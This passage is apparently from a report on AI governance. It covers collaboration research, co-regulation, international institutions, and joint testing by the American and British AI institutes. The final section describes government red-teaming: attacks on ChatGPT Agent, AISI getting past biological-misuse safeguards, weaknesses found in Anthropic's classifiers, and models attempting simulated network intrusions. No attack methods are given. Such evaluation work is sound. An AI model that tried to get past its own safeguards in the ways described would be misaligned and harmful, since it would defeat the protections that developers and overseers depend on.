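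In *Collaborative Governance*, an overview of the field, Voets, Brandsen and colleagues (2021) find both frameworks too idealised, saying that neither allows for unequal power and information. The criticism fits the general tone of both works, which dwell on trust and shared purpose, but it is unfair to Ansell and Gash, whose first conditional claim is about unequal power. On this point Voets and colleagues prefer Bryson, Crosby and Stone, who expect conflict and ask who answers for the results. They also point out that governments sometimes order organisations to collaborate. Ansell and Gash had warned that such orders can hide a lack of commitment.

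### Why collaborations stall

Huxham and Vangen (2009) give a gloomier account in *Doing Things Collaboratively*, first published in 2004. For 15 years they worked as facilitators, consultants and trainers with people in business alliances and public partnerships, and recorded what those people told them. They use the term "collaborative advantage" for a group achieving something that no member could have achieved alone. Very often they instead found "collaborative inertia", in which the group achieves almost nothing, or gets results only slowly and painfully.

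Disagreement over aims is a common cause of trouble in collaborations. Besides the official purpose, each organisation has its own aims, and so does each person it sends. They may hide some of these aims or wrongly assume that everyone knows them. One company in an alliance cared little about the alliance's declared purpose and mainly wanted experience of doing business in China. Similarly, one AI institute might join a joint test to get access to a model, while its partner wanted influence over international standards. They could work together well until someone proposed testing a model that both could already download, which would give the first institute no new access.

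Members also tend to think that power belongs to whoever pays, and overlook that some of it lies with the people who choose the chair, the date or the venue, and with the office that runs things between meetings. Trust rarely exists at the outset, so Huxham and Vangen suggest building it by taking a small risk on a modest project and trying something harder once that succeeds. A reorganisation or a change of job can quickly undo this work. The American AI center lost two directors within months in 2026, and its foreign partners had to start again with someone new each time.

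Dealing with many partnerships and partners wears people out. When a manager at a careers advice organisation heard that someone attended meetings of five partnerships, the manager said their own organisation belonged to 56. Many participants could not name all their partners without looking them up.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the staff time needed for coordination can grow. Suppose every institute in a group plans to do the same piece of research, which takes 30 staff-weeks. If they share the research, they do it only once, but each pair of institutes must spend 2 staff-weeks agreeing on methods and secrecy.

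| Members | Cost if each works alone | Cost if they share | Staff-weeks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| 15 | 450 | 240 | 210 |
| 20 | 600 | 410 | 190 |
| 30 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

In this example, each new member after the 16th costs the group more than it saves. Having a central office deal with each member separately would keep the cost down but give that office a good deal of power.

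Some of Huxham and Vangen's practical advice conflicts with Ansell and Gash's. Huxham and Vangen say that groups that can't agree on their aims should sometimes start work anyway, because a full discussion may reveal differences that nobody can settle. They also say that successful leaders combine patient encouragement with manipulation and some ruthlessness. A member of one city partnership credited its success to a convenor who threw out people who weren't doing their share, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to include everyone. It is also harder to throw members out when they are governments.

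Their strongest recommendation is to avoid collaborating unless the potential advantage is clear. Organisations that call in a consultant probably have more trouble than most, so these observations may exaggerate how often collaborations stall, and they don't include a count of successes and failures. Still, it is sensible to expect those who want to collaborate to justify it. Two AI institutes should be able to name something they could not do apart, such as combining one's secret intelligence about attackers with the other's laboratory.

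### Whether the rivers got cleaner

Water quality is a better test of collaboration than participants' opinions, because chemists can measure it regardless of how well the people managing the water get along. *Does Collaboration Make Any Difference?* (Scott, 2015) used samples that the US Environmental Protection Agency took from 357 streams in 2004 and 2005 and again in 2008 and 2009. The agency had chosen the sites at random within each region and stream size, whereas most earlier researchers had picked places because of how people managed them or how they had turned out.

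For each site, Scott searched plans, reports and membership lists to find out whether the surrounding watershed (the land that drains into the stream) had an active collaborative group that included at least one public body. Some of these groups consisted entirely of local governments, so they resemble joint oversight more closely than many of Ansell and Gash's cases do. Scott then compared the sites on six measures: nitrogen, phosphorus, the cloudiness of the water, natural habitat in the stream, plants along its banks, and the small animals living on its bed.

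The selection problem arises here too. Richer areas, for example, may be more likely to form groups and also to have cleaner water. Scott therefore used each watershed's land use, income, population density, size, region, and pollution permits and enforcement to estimate its chance of having a group. The comparison gave more weight to watersheds without a group if they closely resembled those with one. A second set of calculations adjusted for other influences on the water, such as roads.

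After these corrections, watersheds with collaborative groups had better water chemistry and better stream habitat. But the corrections account only for measured differences. Residents who care about their river might both join a group and pollute less, for example, and census data wouldn't show that. Scott accepts that such differences could make the groups look more effective than they are, but expects the error to be small. The study also couldn't compare each stream before and after its group began, because some groups may have started work before the first samples were taken.

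Groups that managed something themselves, such as land use or salmon recovery, also had larger gains than groups that only planned or coordinated. However, governments may give management tasks to groups that are already doing well, so giving a weak group more to do would not necessarily improve it. Having a paid coordinator, a list of specific goals or more kinds of members made little difference, although many writers recommend all three. The study recorded only whether a group had a coordinator, not how hard that person worked.

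Other outcome research gives less reason for confidence. Scott cites Newig and Fritsch's comparison of cases as showing that collaboration alone does not necessarily improve results. In *Assessing the Outcomes of Collaborative Governance in Federal Hydropower Licensing*, Ulibarri (2014) describes earlier evidence as mixed on whether collaboration makes decisions more effective. Six years after the rivers study, Voets and colleagues still complained that too few researchers measured outcomes.

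A group may improve water quality and still not be worth its cost. The rivers study compared watersheds with a group to similar ones without, so it can't rule out that a government would have done better by spending the same money on pollution inspectors. *Is collaboration a good investment?* (2015), a draft paper on watershed councils, says it is unclear whether public funding for such efforts pays off in environmental results.

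If the finding about management also applies to AI, overseers would gain more from running a difficult test together than from writing another guide together. Evidence about nitrogen in streams is far removed from AI oversight, but institutes could easily check the idea by recording which of their joint projects led a developer to fix something.

### Four British regulators

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial services. Each enforces its own laws, and none can give the others orders. One AI product may concern several of them. If a bank trained a chatbot on its customers' messages, for example, the financial regulator would care about the chatbot's advice, and the data protection regulator would care about the bank's use of the messages.

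The forum has several of the conditions that favour collaboration. Its members work in the same country and deal with many of the same companies, year after year. They also need each other, because a company can't obey two contradictory instructions. For example, the competition regulator might want a large company to share data with smaller rivals, while the data protection regulator worries about people's privacy.

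The weakness of a forum of equals is that each regulator can still decide alone. Members can explain how their rules fit together and warn each other of a clash, but only Parliament can remove a clash in the laws themselves. Nobody can make a reluctant member contribute staff, and each member may regard its own cases as more urgent.

In 2024 the forum began piloting a joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. A company whose question about AI or another digital product fell under more than one regulator could ask once and get one informal reply. This is the sort of small, concrete joint project that Ansell and Gash recommend.

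The number of companies that used the service, and how much they liked it, would be process results of the kind common in the older research. A more informative measure would be whether those companies broke fewer rules, or launched lawful products sooner, than similar companies that had asked each regulator separately. Companies that seek advice are probably more careful than those that don't, so a simple comparison would make the service look more effective than it is. If more companies applied than the regulators could help, the regulators could choose among suitable applicants at random and, a year later, compare those they helped with those they didn't.

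### Letting developers help to write the rules

In co-regulation, companies help a public authority write or enforce the rules that apply to them. The main argument for it in AI is that developers know things overseers don't, such as which tests a model can cheat on and how long a safeguard takes to build. They also control access to unreleased models. A company that has helped shape a rule may also follow it more willingly. Ansell and Gash found that once participants reach a working consensus, they can sometimes carry out the decision quite fast.

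The same knowledge gives developers influence. A developer can send ten specialists to every meeting, while a charity for older people may have nobody who can follow the discussion. In Ontario, the provincial government tried to make policy on job training and workplace safety collaboratively, but companies bypassed the process through their informal access to senior officials. American environmental groups often distrust collaborative forums because they think industry has the advantage there.

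This imbalance is worse for AI than for most subjects. Ansell and Gash cite research showing that people are harder to represent when they are scattered and when the harm lies far in the future. An engineered pandemic could harm nearly everyone, so no particular group has a special reason to show up and argue about the risk. An overseer that shares decisions with developers would have to speak for those people itself or pay independent experts to do so. Otherwise, developers could gradually capture the overseer through a process that looks respectable.

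Co-regulation can also make it unclear who is to blame. If a developer and a regulator write a test together and the test misses a dangerous skill, the developer can say it followed the approved method, and the regulator can say the industry endorsed it. Voets and colleagues warn that politicians sometimes set up collaborations to put off a hard decision and have someone to blame later. They add that these collaborations often have no clear plan for measuring their results.

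A University of Washington dissertation, *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance* (2024), compares co-regulation of online content in South Korea's web comics and news industries. It also includes a study in which legal experts helped develop principles for AI systems that give legal advice. The dissertation concludes that authorities should adjust participation to people's needs, motives and circumstances rather than maximize it. It finds that involving many parties is crucial, but sharing responsibility among them can leave accountability too diffuse.

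Two industries in one country are a small sample, and web comics are easier for the public to check than AI models. Anyone can read a published comic and complain about it, which provides a check on lenient oversight, but outsiders need the company's permission to inspect an unreleased model. Co-regulation that works tolerably for comics could therefore fail for AI without anyone noticing.

Overseers can get much of the benefit of collaboration by dividing the work according to each side's knowledge and interests. Developers can explain how their systems work, point out flaws in a draft test and help to establish facts that both sides will accept. The overseer then decides alone which results are too dangerous for release, because developers have the least knowledge to add on that question and the largest stake in the answer. Ansell and Gash would call this consultation, and it would probably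 win less loyalty from the companies than a shared decision. But if the threshold later proved too lax, the public would know to hold the overseer responsible.

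## One institution, a network, or many separate ones

Governments that want to cooperate on AI can build one international institution, connect the bodies they already have, or leave each body to its own subject. International law has examples of all three. Trade has a central institution, the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) searched this history for lessons about AI. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Its opposite, which they call fragmentation, is a patchwork of bodies that deal with one subject but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Of the six considerations they weigh, political power and efficiency favour centralisation, while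 slowness and the difficulty of getting many members to agree to strict rules count against it. Forum shopping and coordination could favour either.

### What trade and climate treaties suggest about AI

A powerful central institution can influence governments even outside its own subject. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. No environmental body has comparable authority, so environmental treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a remedy. AI institutions could clash in similar ways. One might promote open-weight models because poor countries can afford them, while another tries to keep the same models from people who would remove their safeguards.

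The WTO is a less encouraging example than it used to be. It has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and a government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing. Cihon and colleagues accept that the big economic institutions had America's express support and may simply have reflected its power. Because so many leading AI developers are American, an AI institution would need the same support, and it could lose that support after one election.

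The efficiency argument carries over better to AI. Each separate treaty has its own meetings, secretariat and reports, a burden lawyers call "treaty congestion". Poor countries and campaign groups suffer most because they can't send someone to every meeting. Suppose a small country's ministry has two AI specialists who each work 44 weeks a year, and following one international forum properly takes 11 staff-weeks. Eight forums would take up all their time. AI specialists are also scarcer than environmental lawyers, and developers can pay them much more than a ministry can.

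Central institutions, however, take a long time to build. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate and eight more to bring it into force. On that timetable, an AI treaty begun in 2026 would take effect in 2037. Trade talks also slowed as more countries joined. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent, or about 3.3 percentage points a month. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent, or about 0.4 points a month. This comparison exaggerates the effect of adding countries, because the later round also covered services and patents and created the WTO.

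An existing institution can act quickly. In 1986, IAEA members adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The agency already had staff, members and a place to meet, and it had just become clear from the disaster what was missing. This suggests that governments could benefit from setting up a modest AI institution before they agree on what it should enforce.

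A central institution may also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target; critics accused the World Health Organization, for example, of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. But Cihon and colleagues point out that many small bodies can be easy to capture too, because only powerful participants have the resources to attend them all. They worry more about a failed institution that survives, since it can block better ones. Governments can reduce that danger by setting an expiry date or requiring renegotiation.

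Negotiators also have to give up strict rules to get wide membership. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate has few binding obligations, partly because negotiators expected the US Senate to reject anything stronger. The United States joined under those weak rules and has since left twice. For AI, the trade-off is milder in one respect. A limit on training the most capable models would work with only a few members, because few countries have the necessary computing power. But those few include the governments least willing to accept a limit. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to split military AI into several small treaties so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them, though these would probably be the least demanding ones.

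Forum shopping means choosing whichever of several institutions is expected to be most favourable. When developing countries tried to deal with patents and copyright in a UN trade body, rich countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, although developing countries protested. Forum shopping can also help a good cause. In the 1990s, campaigners and sympathetic governments gave up on stalled UN talks about landmines and wrote a separate ban, the Ottawa Treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most of the world still benefited, because a country that stops laying mines makes its own land safer whatever others do. But an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

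Companies can also choose the forum that suits them best. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments drafted by a British foundation. A few weeks earlier, it had stayed out of the Paris Call, a French-led declaration with more demanding terms for developers on outside testing and shutdown. Google seems to have preferred the less demanding forum, though it may have objected to a particular clause.

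The evidence on coordination is the most evenly balanced. Separate bodies sometimes organise themselves. Several organisations cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often at the request of members of the UN climate convention, and overlapping trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO. The trade process took decades, with much forum shopping and inaction along the way. AI bodies may not have that long, even if they are on the same path.

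Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central institution would be worse than fragmentation. They advise governments to see whether existing bodies organise themselves before trying to replace them. That advice takes little effort to follow, but it assumes that waiting is safe.

### Governing without a centre

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom defended polycentric governance, in which many authorities of different sizes each make rules within their own domain. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police departments and found that large ones never did better overall than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Crime laboratories and radio dispatch were different, because a few large producers could run them for many departments.

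In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), Ostrom applied the idea to the climate. Cities, regions and companies can act without waiting for a world treaty, and governments can learn by comparing what each tries. She thought this worked best if information networks and monitoring connected the separate efforts, and she knew that polluters could move to where the rules were weakest.

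For AI, the police findings suggest that national or local bodies should oversee hiring programs and insurance chatbots, and that a few shared laboratories should run expensive biological tests. Countries can also learn by trying different rules when the harms are local. If ten countries regulate chatbots in ten ways, the worst rule hurts only one country, and the other nine can learn from it. This approach does not suit engineered viruses, because one country's failed rule could harm everyone before other countries learned from it.

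*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) describes a regime complex as a set of loosely linked institutions with overlapping members, midway between a single comprehensive institution and complete fragmentation. The climate complex includes the UN convention, the Montreal Protocol, development banks, clubs of large emitters and bilateral deals. Keohane and Victor think it developed because governments had different interests and the future was uncertain, so different coalitions formed around different parts of the problem. Such a complex can adapt more easily than one big treaty, but it turns into confusion or deadlock unless the rules of its parts are clear and compatible and each part answers to somebody.

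*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) makes the most direct case for leaving AI governance decentralised. It calls efforts to consolidate governance premature and favours a "network of networks", modelled on the internet. Groups of governments, companies and experts would form around each problem. Some would duplicate each other's work, and if one failed the others would carry on. The paper also predicts that information will spread faster as the number of connections grows. Doubling the number of bodies from ten to twenty raises the number of possible connections between them from 45 to 190.

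Each connection also takes staff time, so the same arithmetic counts partly against them. The internet is a good model for only some AI problems. It has no central governing body because it hardly needs one. A computer that ignores the common protocols can't connect, so nearly everyone follows them willingly. Common settings for AI tests work the same way, but a developer gains by breaking a promise to delay a profitable model. Having many routes lets a message get around a broken cable, but it could also let a developer get around a strict regulator. Kerry and colleagues themselves take a warning from the internet, whose engineers had to add security and privacy later.

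### Who acts in an emergency

Defenders of a central institution reply that a network has no one to act when something goes wrong. Suppose thieves copy a model that can break into hospital computers, and ten governments must all block the servers that offer it. If each government independently has a 90 percent chance of acting within a day, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent.

The reply is strong, but a central institution can act only if governments have given it the power beforehand, and they rarely give away power over their own security. The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Separate authorities can also move fast. After the second 737 MAX crash, China, the European Union and the United States all grounded the plane within three days, though no world aviation regulator existed to order it. This would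 be harder with AI, because a country can close its airspace to a plane but can't stop a copied model at its border.

A group of leaders has proposed something in between. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared in September with signers from 20 countries and the European Commission, asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". An institution that could only convene states couldn't shut down an AI system, but it would settle who calls the states together.

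A network could do much of this without a new institution. Its members would need to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, which office takes urgent calls at any hour, and what each of them will do when warned. Like a central institution, the network would still depend on the developer or its home government to stop the model.

### Matching the institution to the problem

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) offers a way to choose between these structures. It assumes that governments design each institution to solve a particular problem. They decide who may join, how many issues the institution covers, how much a central body does, how much control each member keeps, and how easily the terms can change. The table gives the main predictions, with examples from AI.

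| Problem | Design that the theory predicts | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members are tempted to cheat | Restricted membership, more issues in the bargain, a stronger central body | A limit on training runs, with access to chips as part of the deal |
| Members disagree about how to divide the gains | Wide membership, more issues, flexible terms | Poor countries accept safety rules and receive computing power |
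| Members can't see what others are doing | A central body that collects information | Common inspectors for data centres |
| Nobody knows what the future holds | Central research, flexible terms, more control for each member | A scientific panel, and rules that expire unless members renew them |
| There are many members | A stronger central body, less control for each member, less flexible terms | A worldwide register of AI incidents |

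On this view, "one institution or many?" is too broad a question because AI involves all of these problems. Testing methods need very little central authority, while a limit on training would need a lot of it, shared among a small number of members.

The theory has conflicting implications when one agreement faces two problems at once. Governments would be tempted to cheat on a limit on training, which favors a small membership, but they would also quarrel over who gains from it, which favors a large one. The theory provides no way to decide which matters more. The obvious answer is to split the subject between two institutions, but if one body handled safety and another handled computing power for poor countries, negotiators could no longer trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

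Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal also set out to explain which designs governments choose. A design can be rational for the governments that chose it without making anyone safer. For example, a country may found an institution to gain prestige or to keep a rival from founding one first.

### How the European Union divides the work

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving each task to a different authority. Under the text adopted in 2024, the European Commission's AI Office is the sole enforcer for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most of the products built on these models, such as a program that sorts job applications. If the same company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office can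 supervise both.

The Act also has procedures for cases that involve more than one authority. If a national authority can't finish an investigation because it can't get information about the model underneath a product, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. If one country restricts a product and another country's authority objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. In November 2025 the Commission proposed putting more of the products under the Office's supervision, which suggests it found the original division of duties awkward.

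A single enforcer prevents forum shopping, where a company picks its regulator by choosing where to locate. Under the EU's data protection law, a company answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main European base. Several of the largest American technology companies chose Ireland, and other countries' authorities complained for years that Irish enforcement was too slow. Under the AI Act, a developer can't get slower enforcement by opening its office in Dublin.

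The Act also shows how slow a central institution can be. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before chatbots had made general-purpose models a political issue, and legislators added the rules on those models during the negotiations. The Commission's enforcement powers over them began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. This took so long even though the Union started with advantages that no world body has, including a court whose rulings members accept and a market that few developers want to lose.

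### Shanghai, Paris and the United Nations

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that ten of the founders are in Africa and twelve in Asia, and that the others include Russia, Serbia and Brazil. The United States is not a member.

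China had proposed WAICO only a year earlier, so a new international organisation need not take as long as Kyoto did. But WAICO was probably quick to set up because it requires little of its members. China says its work will consist of practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which makes it closer to a development agency than an inspectorate. By November, founding membership had grown to 38. China was the first to ratify, and the organisation was not yet fully operating.

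WAICO has the legal form of a central institution, with a treaty and a headquarters, but in practice it is one part of a regime complex because many governments with large AI industries have not joined. It could still matter a great deal to a country that wants cheap models and training for its engineers, and such a country might adopt Chinese testing standards along with them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, is a looser arrangement of governments and companies. In the text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models that builds on existing bodies, including the international network of testing institutes. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share warnings of serious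 incidents. Developers promise ways to shut down models they control. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse.

Official copies of the declaration differ in their signers and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and notes that others may still join. The Dutch list from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The French and Dutch copies call for urgent results on "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy.

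The absentees matter more than these discrepancies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. The cooperation is shallow because most of the developers that signed already test their models and publish some results. The declaration's most useful promise is probably the standard format, which would let outsiders compare results across institutes.

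Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

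The UN has already set up two bodies that could help. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres described a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence and a Global Dialogue that gives each a voice. Neither can force developers to do anything. A year is enough for nearly 200 governments to agree on definitions and a way to report incidents, but the history of the climate talks suggests it is far too short for them to agree on strict rules.

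These arrangements form a regime complex, and some of its parts have begun to connect. Five of the Paris Call's first six governments had signed the September call for control of frontier models, and the Paris text mentions that call by name. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO and also signed the September call. Cihon and colleagues suggested judging such a complex by whether its parts contradict each other, complement each other, and fill gaps. So far there are few contradictions, mainly because few of the rules are binding. The largest gap is in emergencies, where leaders have asked for an institution to convene governments but nobody has created one.

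### Barriers that have eased and hardened

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Global AI governance* that ambitious new institutions for AI would be hard to create because AI is central to competition between great powers, existing international institutions work badly, and governments disagree about which problems to address first. The researchers recommended strengthening and connecting the bodies that already exist.

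The disagreement over priorities has eased the most. Poorer countries have often cared more about getting access to AI than about the dangers of the most advanced models. Participants in Barbados called for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, and also proposed regional pools of computing power that poorer countries could share. The September call also promised stronger oversight without widening the gap in access. Its signers included Kenya, South Africa and Singapore as well as wealthy European countries. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal would expect this sort of bargain across issues, though nobody has yet had to give anything up for it.

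In the United States, by contrast, President Trump brought together technology executives in September to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A government that takes this approach has little reason to support an international inspector.

International institutions work slightly better than they did in 2024, at least for sharing evidence. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue are new, and the Security Council has debated AI. These institutions' power to make decisions has hardly changed, because most UN forums still require consensus and the great powers still have their vetoes.

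Rivalry between the great powers has produced separate institutions. China now has its own organisation in Shanghai, and most of the Paris Call's signers are American allies. Institutions become harder to merge once each side has its own staff and standards. Talks between the United States and China have eased the rivalry a little, but only on matters such as reporting incidents, where neither gives up much.

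Under these conditions, connecting existing bodies is still better than creating a single world institution. Connected bodies can agree on test formats, incident reports and an emergency contact while the United States and China continue to argue. A limit on the most dangerous training, however, would need a small agreement with strong inspection, and it could not begin without those two governments.

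## What AI testing institutes have found together and alone

CAISI and AISI, the American and British testing institutes, provide the most direct evidence on whether two AI overseers do better together than alone. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. By the end of that year they had jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI's list of announcements. Their 2025 work is easier to assess because OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of it on 12 September that year.

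### What the developers reported in 2025

CAISI and UK AISI did different work for OpenAI. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that visits websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. It found two new weaknesses that, under some conditions, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but after further work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

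AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the products' launches in July and August. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. The two teams met about once a week. AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again.

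AISI's testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its filters, but it didn't publish how long these fixes took. By the end of the testing, AISI could still get past the whole system, but only with sophisticated methods that triggered many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger than before. Its testing was only one possible cause of the improvement, since OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours.

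Both institutes examined Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard made up of filters that detect attempts to get harmful help from Claude. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that they worked under separate agreements. Anthropic gave them early versions of the filters, models with protection ranging from none to full, documents on the design and its known weaknesses, and the scores the filters gave each attempt. Its staff were in touch with the testers daily at critical times. The testers found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic fixed some individually, but one led it to redesign the safeguard.

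In the OpenAI work, the institutes divided the testing between them. This covered two dangers instead of one, but neither institute checked the other's results, so CAISI would not have caught a biological weakness that AISI missed. In the Anthropic work, both institutes attacked the same filters, which could have shown how much a second examiner adds. But Anthropic credited the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what, how many weaknesses there were, or how long the repairs took. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praises the British-American partnership but does not separate the two contributions either.

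The number of reports doesn't show which institute did better. AISI worked for longer, on a different problem, and with help that real attackers don't have. OpenAI says outsiders would have had much more trouble finding some of the same failures. Both developers also chose what to publish and had reason to describe the work favourably. Still, a one-day repair and a redesign are changes in behaviour, so they are better evidence than a promise to cooperate. They are good evidence for outside testing, but they don't show that two institutes achieved more than one would have.

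### A joint verdict on Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a single set of findings on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes issued preliminary results on 23 July and updated them in August. Two governments can therefore reach a joint conclusion within a week, at least when they run only a few tests.

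One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which attackers can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

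The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

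NIST lists several limits. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institutes also tested the closed American models with safeguards off, so the results compare the models' skills rather than what the public can do with them.

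Working jointly could have made the results more reliable, because ten attempts is a small sample. Suppose Kimi K3 completes the network attack one time in ten on average. An institute that made ten attempts alone would see no success 35 percent of the time, and might report that the model couldn't do it. If two institutes made ten attempts each and pooled the results, that chance would fall to 12 percent. But CAISI and AISI did not say who ran which test, so readers can't tell whether one institute repeated the other's work.

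A joint verdict is also more credible. CAISI's tasks include defending American technology against foreign regulation, so a purely American finding that a Chinese model trails American ones might look self-interested. Britain has less at stake commercially, so its agreement should help persuade countries choosing between Chinese and American models. It would probably do little to persuade the Chinese government, because Britain and America are allies.

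AISI also studied Chinese models on its own that month. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI had assessed the same two models, so the institutes could publish their scores side by side with almost no extra work.

### The International Network

The ten-member testing network has mostly worked on methods. In July 2025 it published a joint exercise on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the main aim as improving the tests, not ranking models. For example, a test that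 checks only an agent's final answer can miss a harmful step the agent took to reach it.

Meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI (2026) wrote that the members' early consensus reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. Each institute would naturally like the others to adopt its methods.

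The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first common guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is mainly for outside evaluators. Singapore's institute also published advice on testing a whole product, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools, instead of only the model. The members plan to work on agents next.

Common settings matter because small choices can change a result. AISI found in 2026 that an agent's measured ability depends on how much computing power the tester lets it use. Two institutes with different limits could give the same model different scores without either making a mistake. If both followed the guide, any remaining difference would be more likely to come from an error.

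Neither Australia's summary of the exercise nor AISI's account of the Seoul meeting includes a figure for how far members' results differed, so it is unclear whether the guide has brought them closer together. To find out, the members could all test the same open-weight model on the same benchmark, first with their usual settings and then with the guide's. If their scores ranged from 20 to 40 percent the first time and from 29 to 33 percent the second, most of the disagreement would have come from differences in their settings.

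### The dispute over first access

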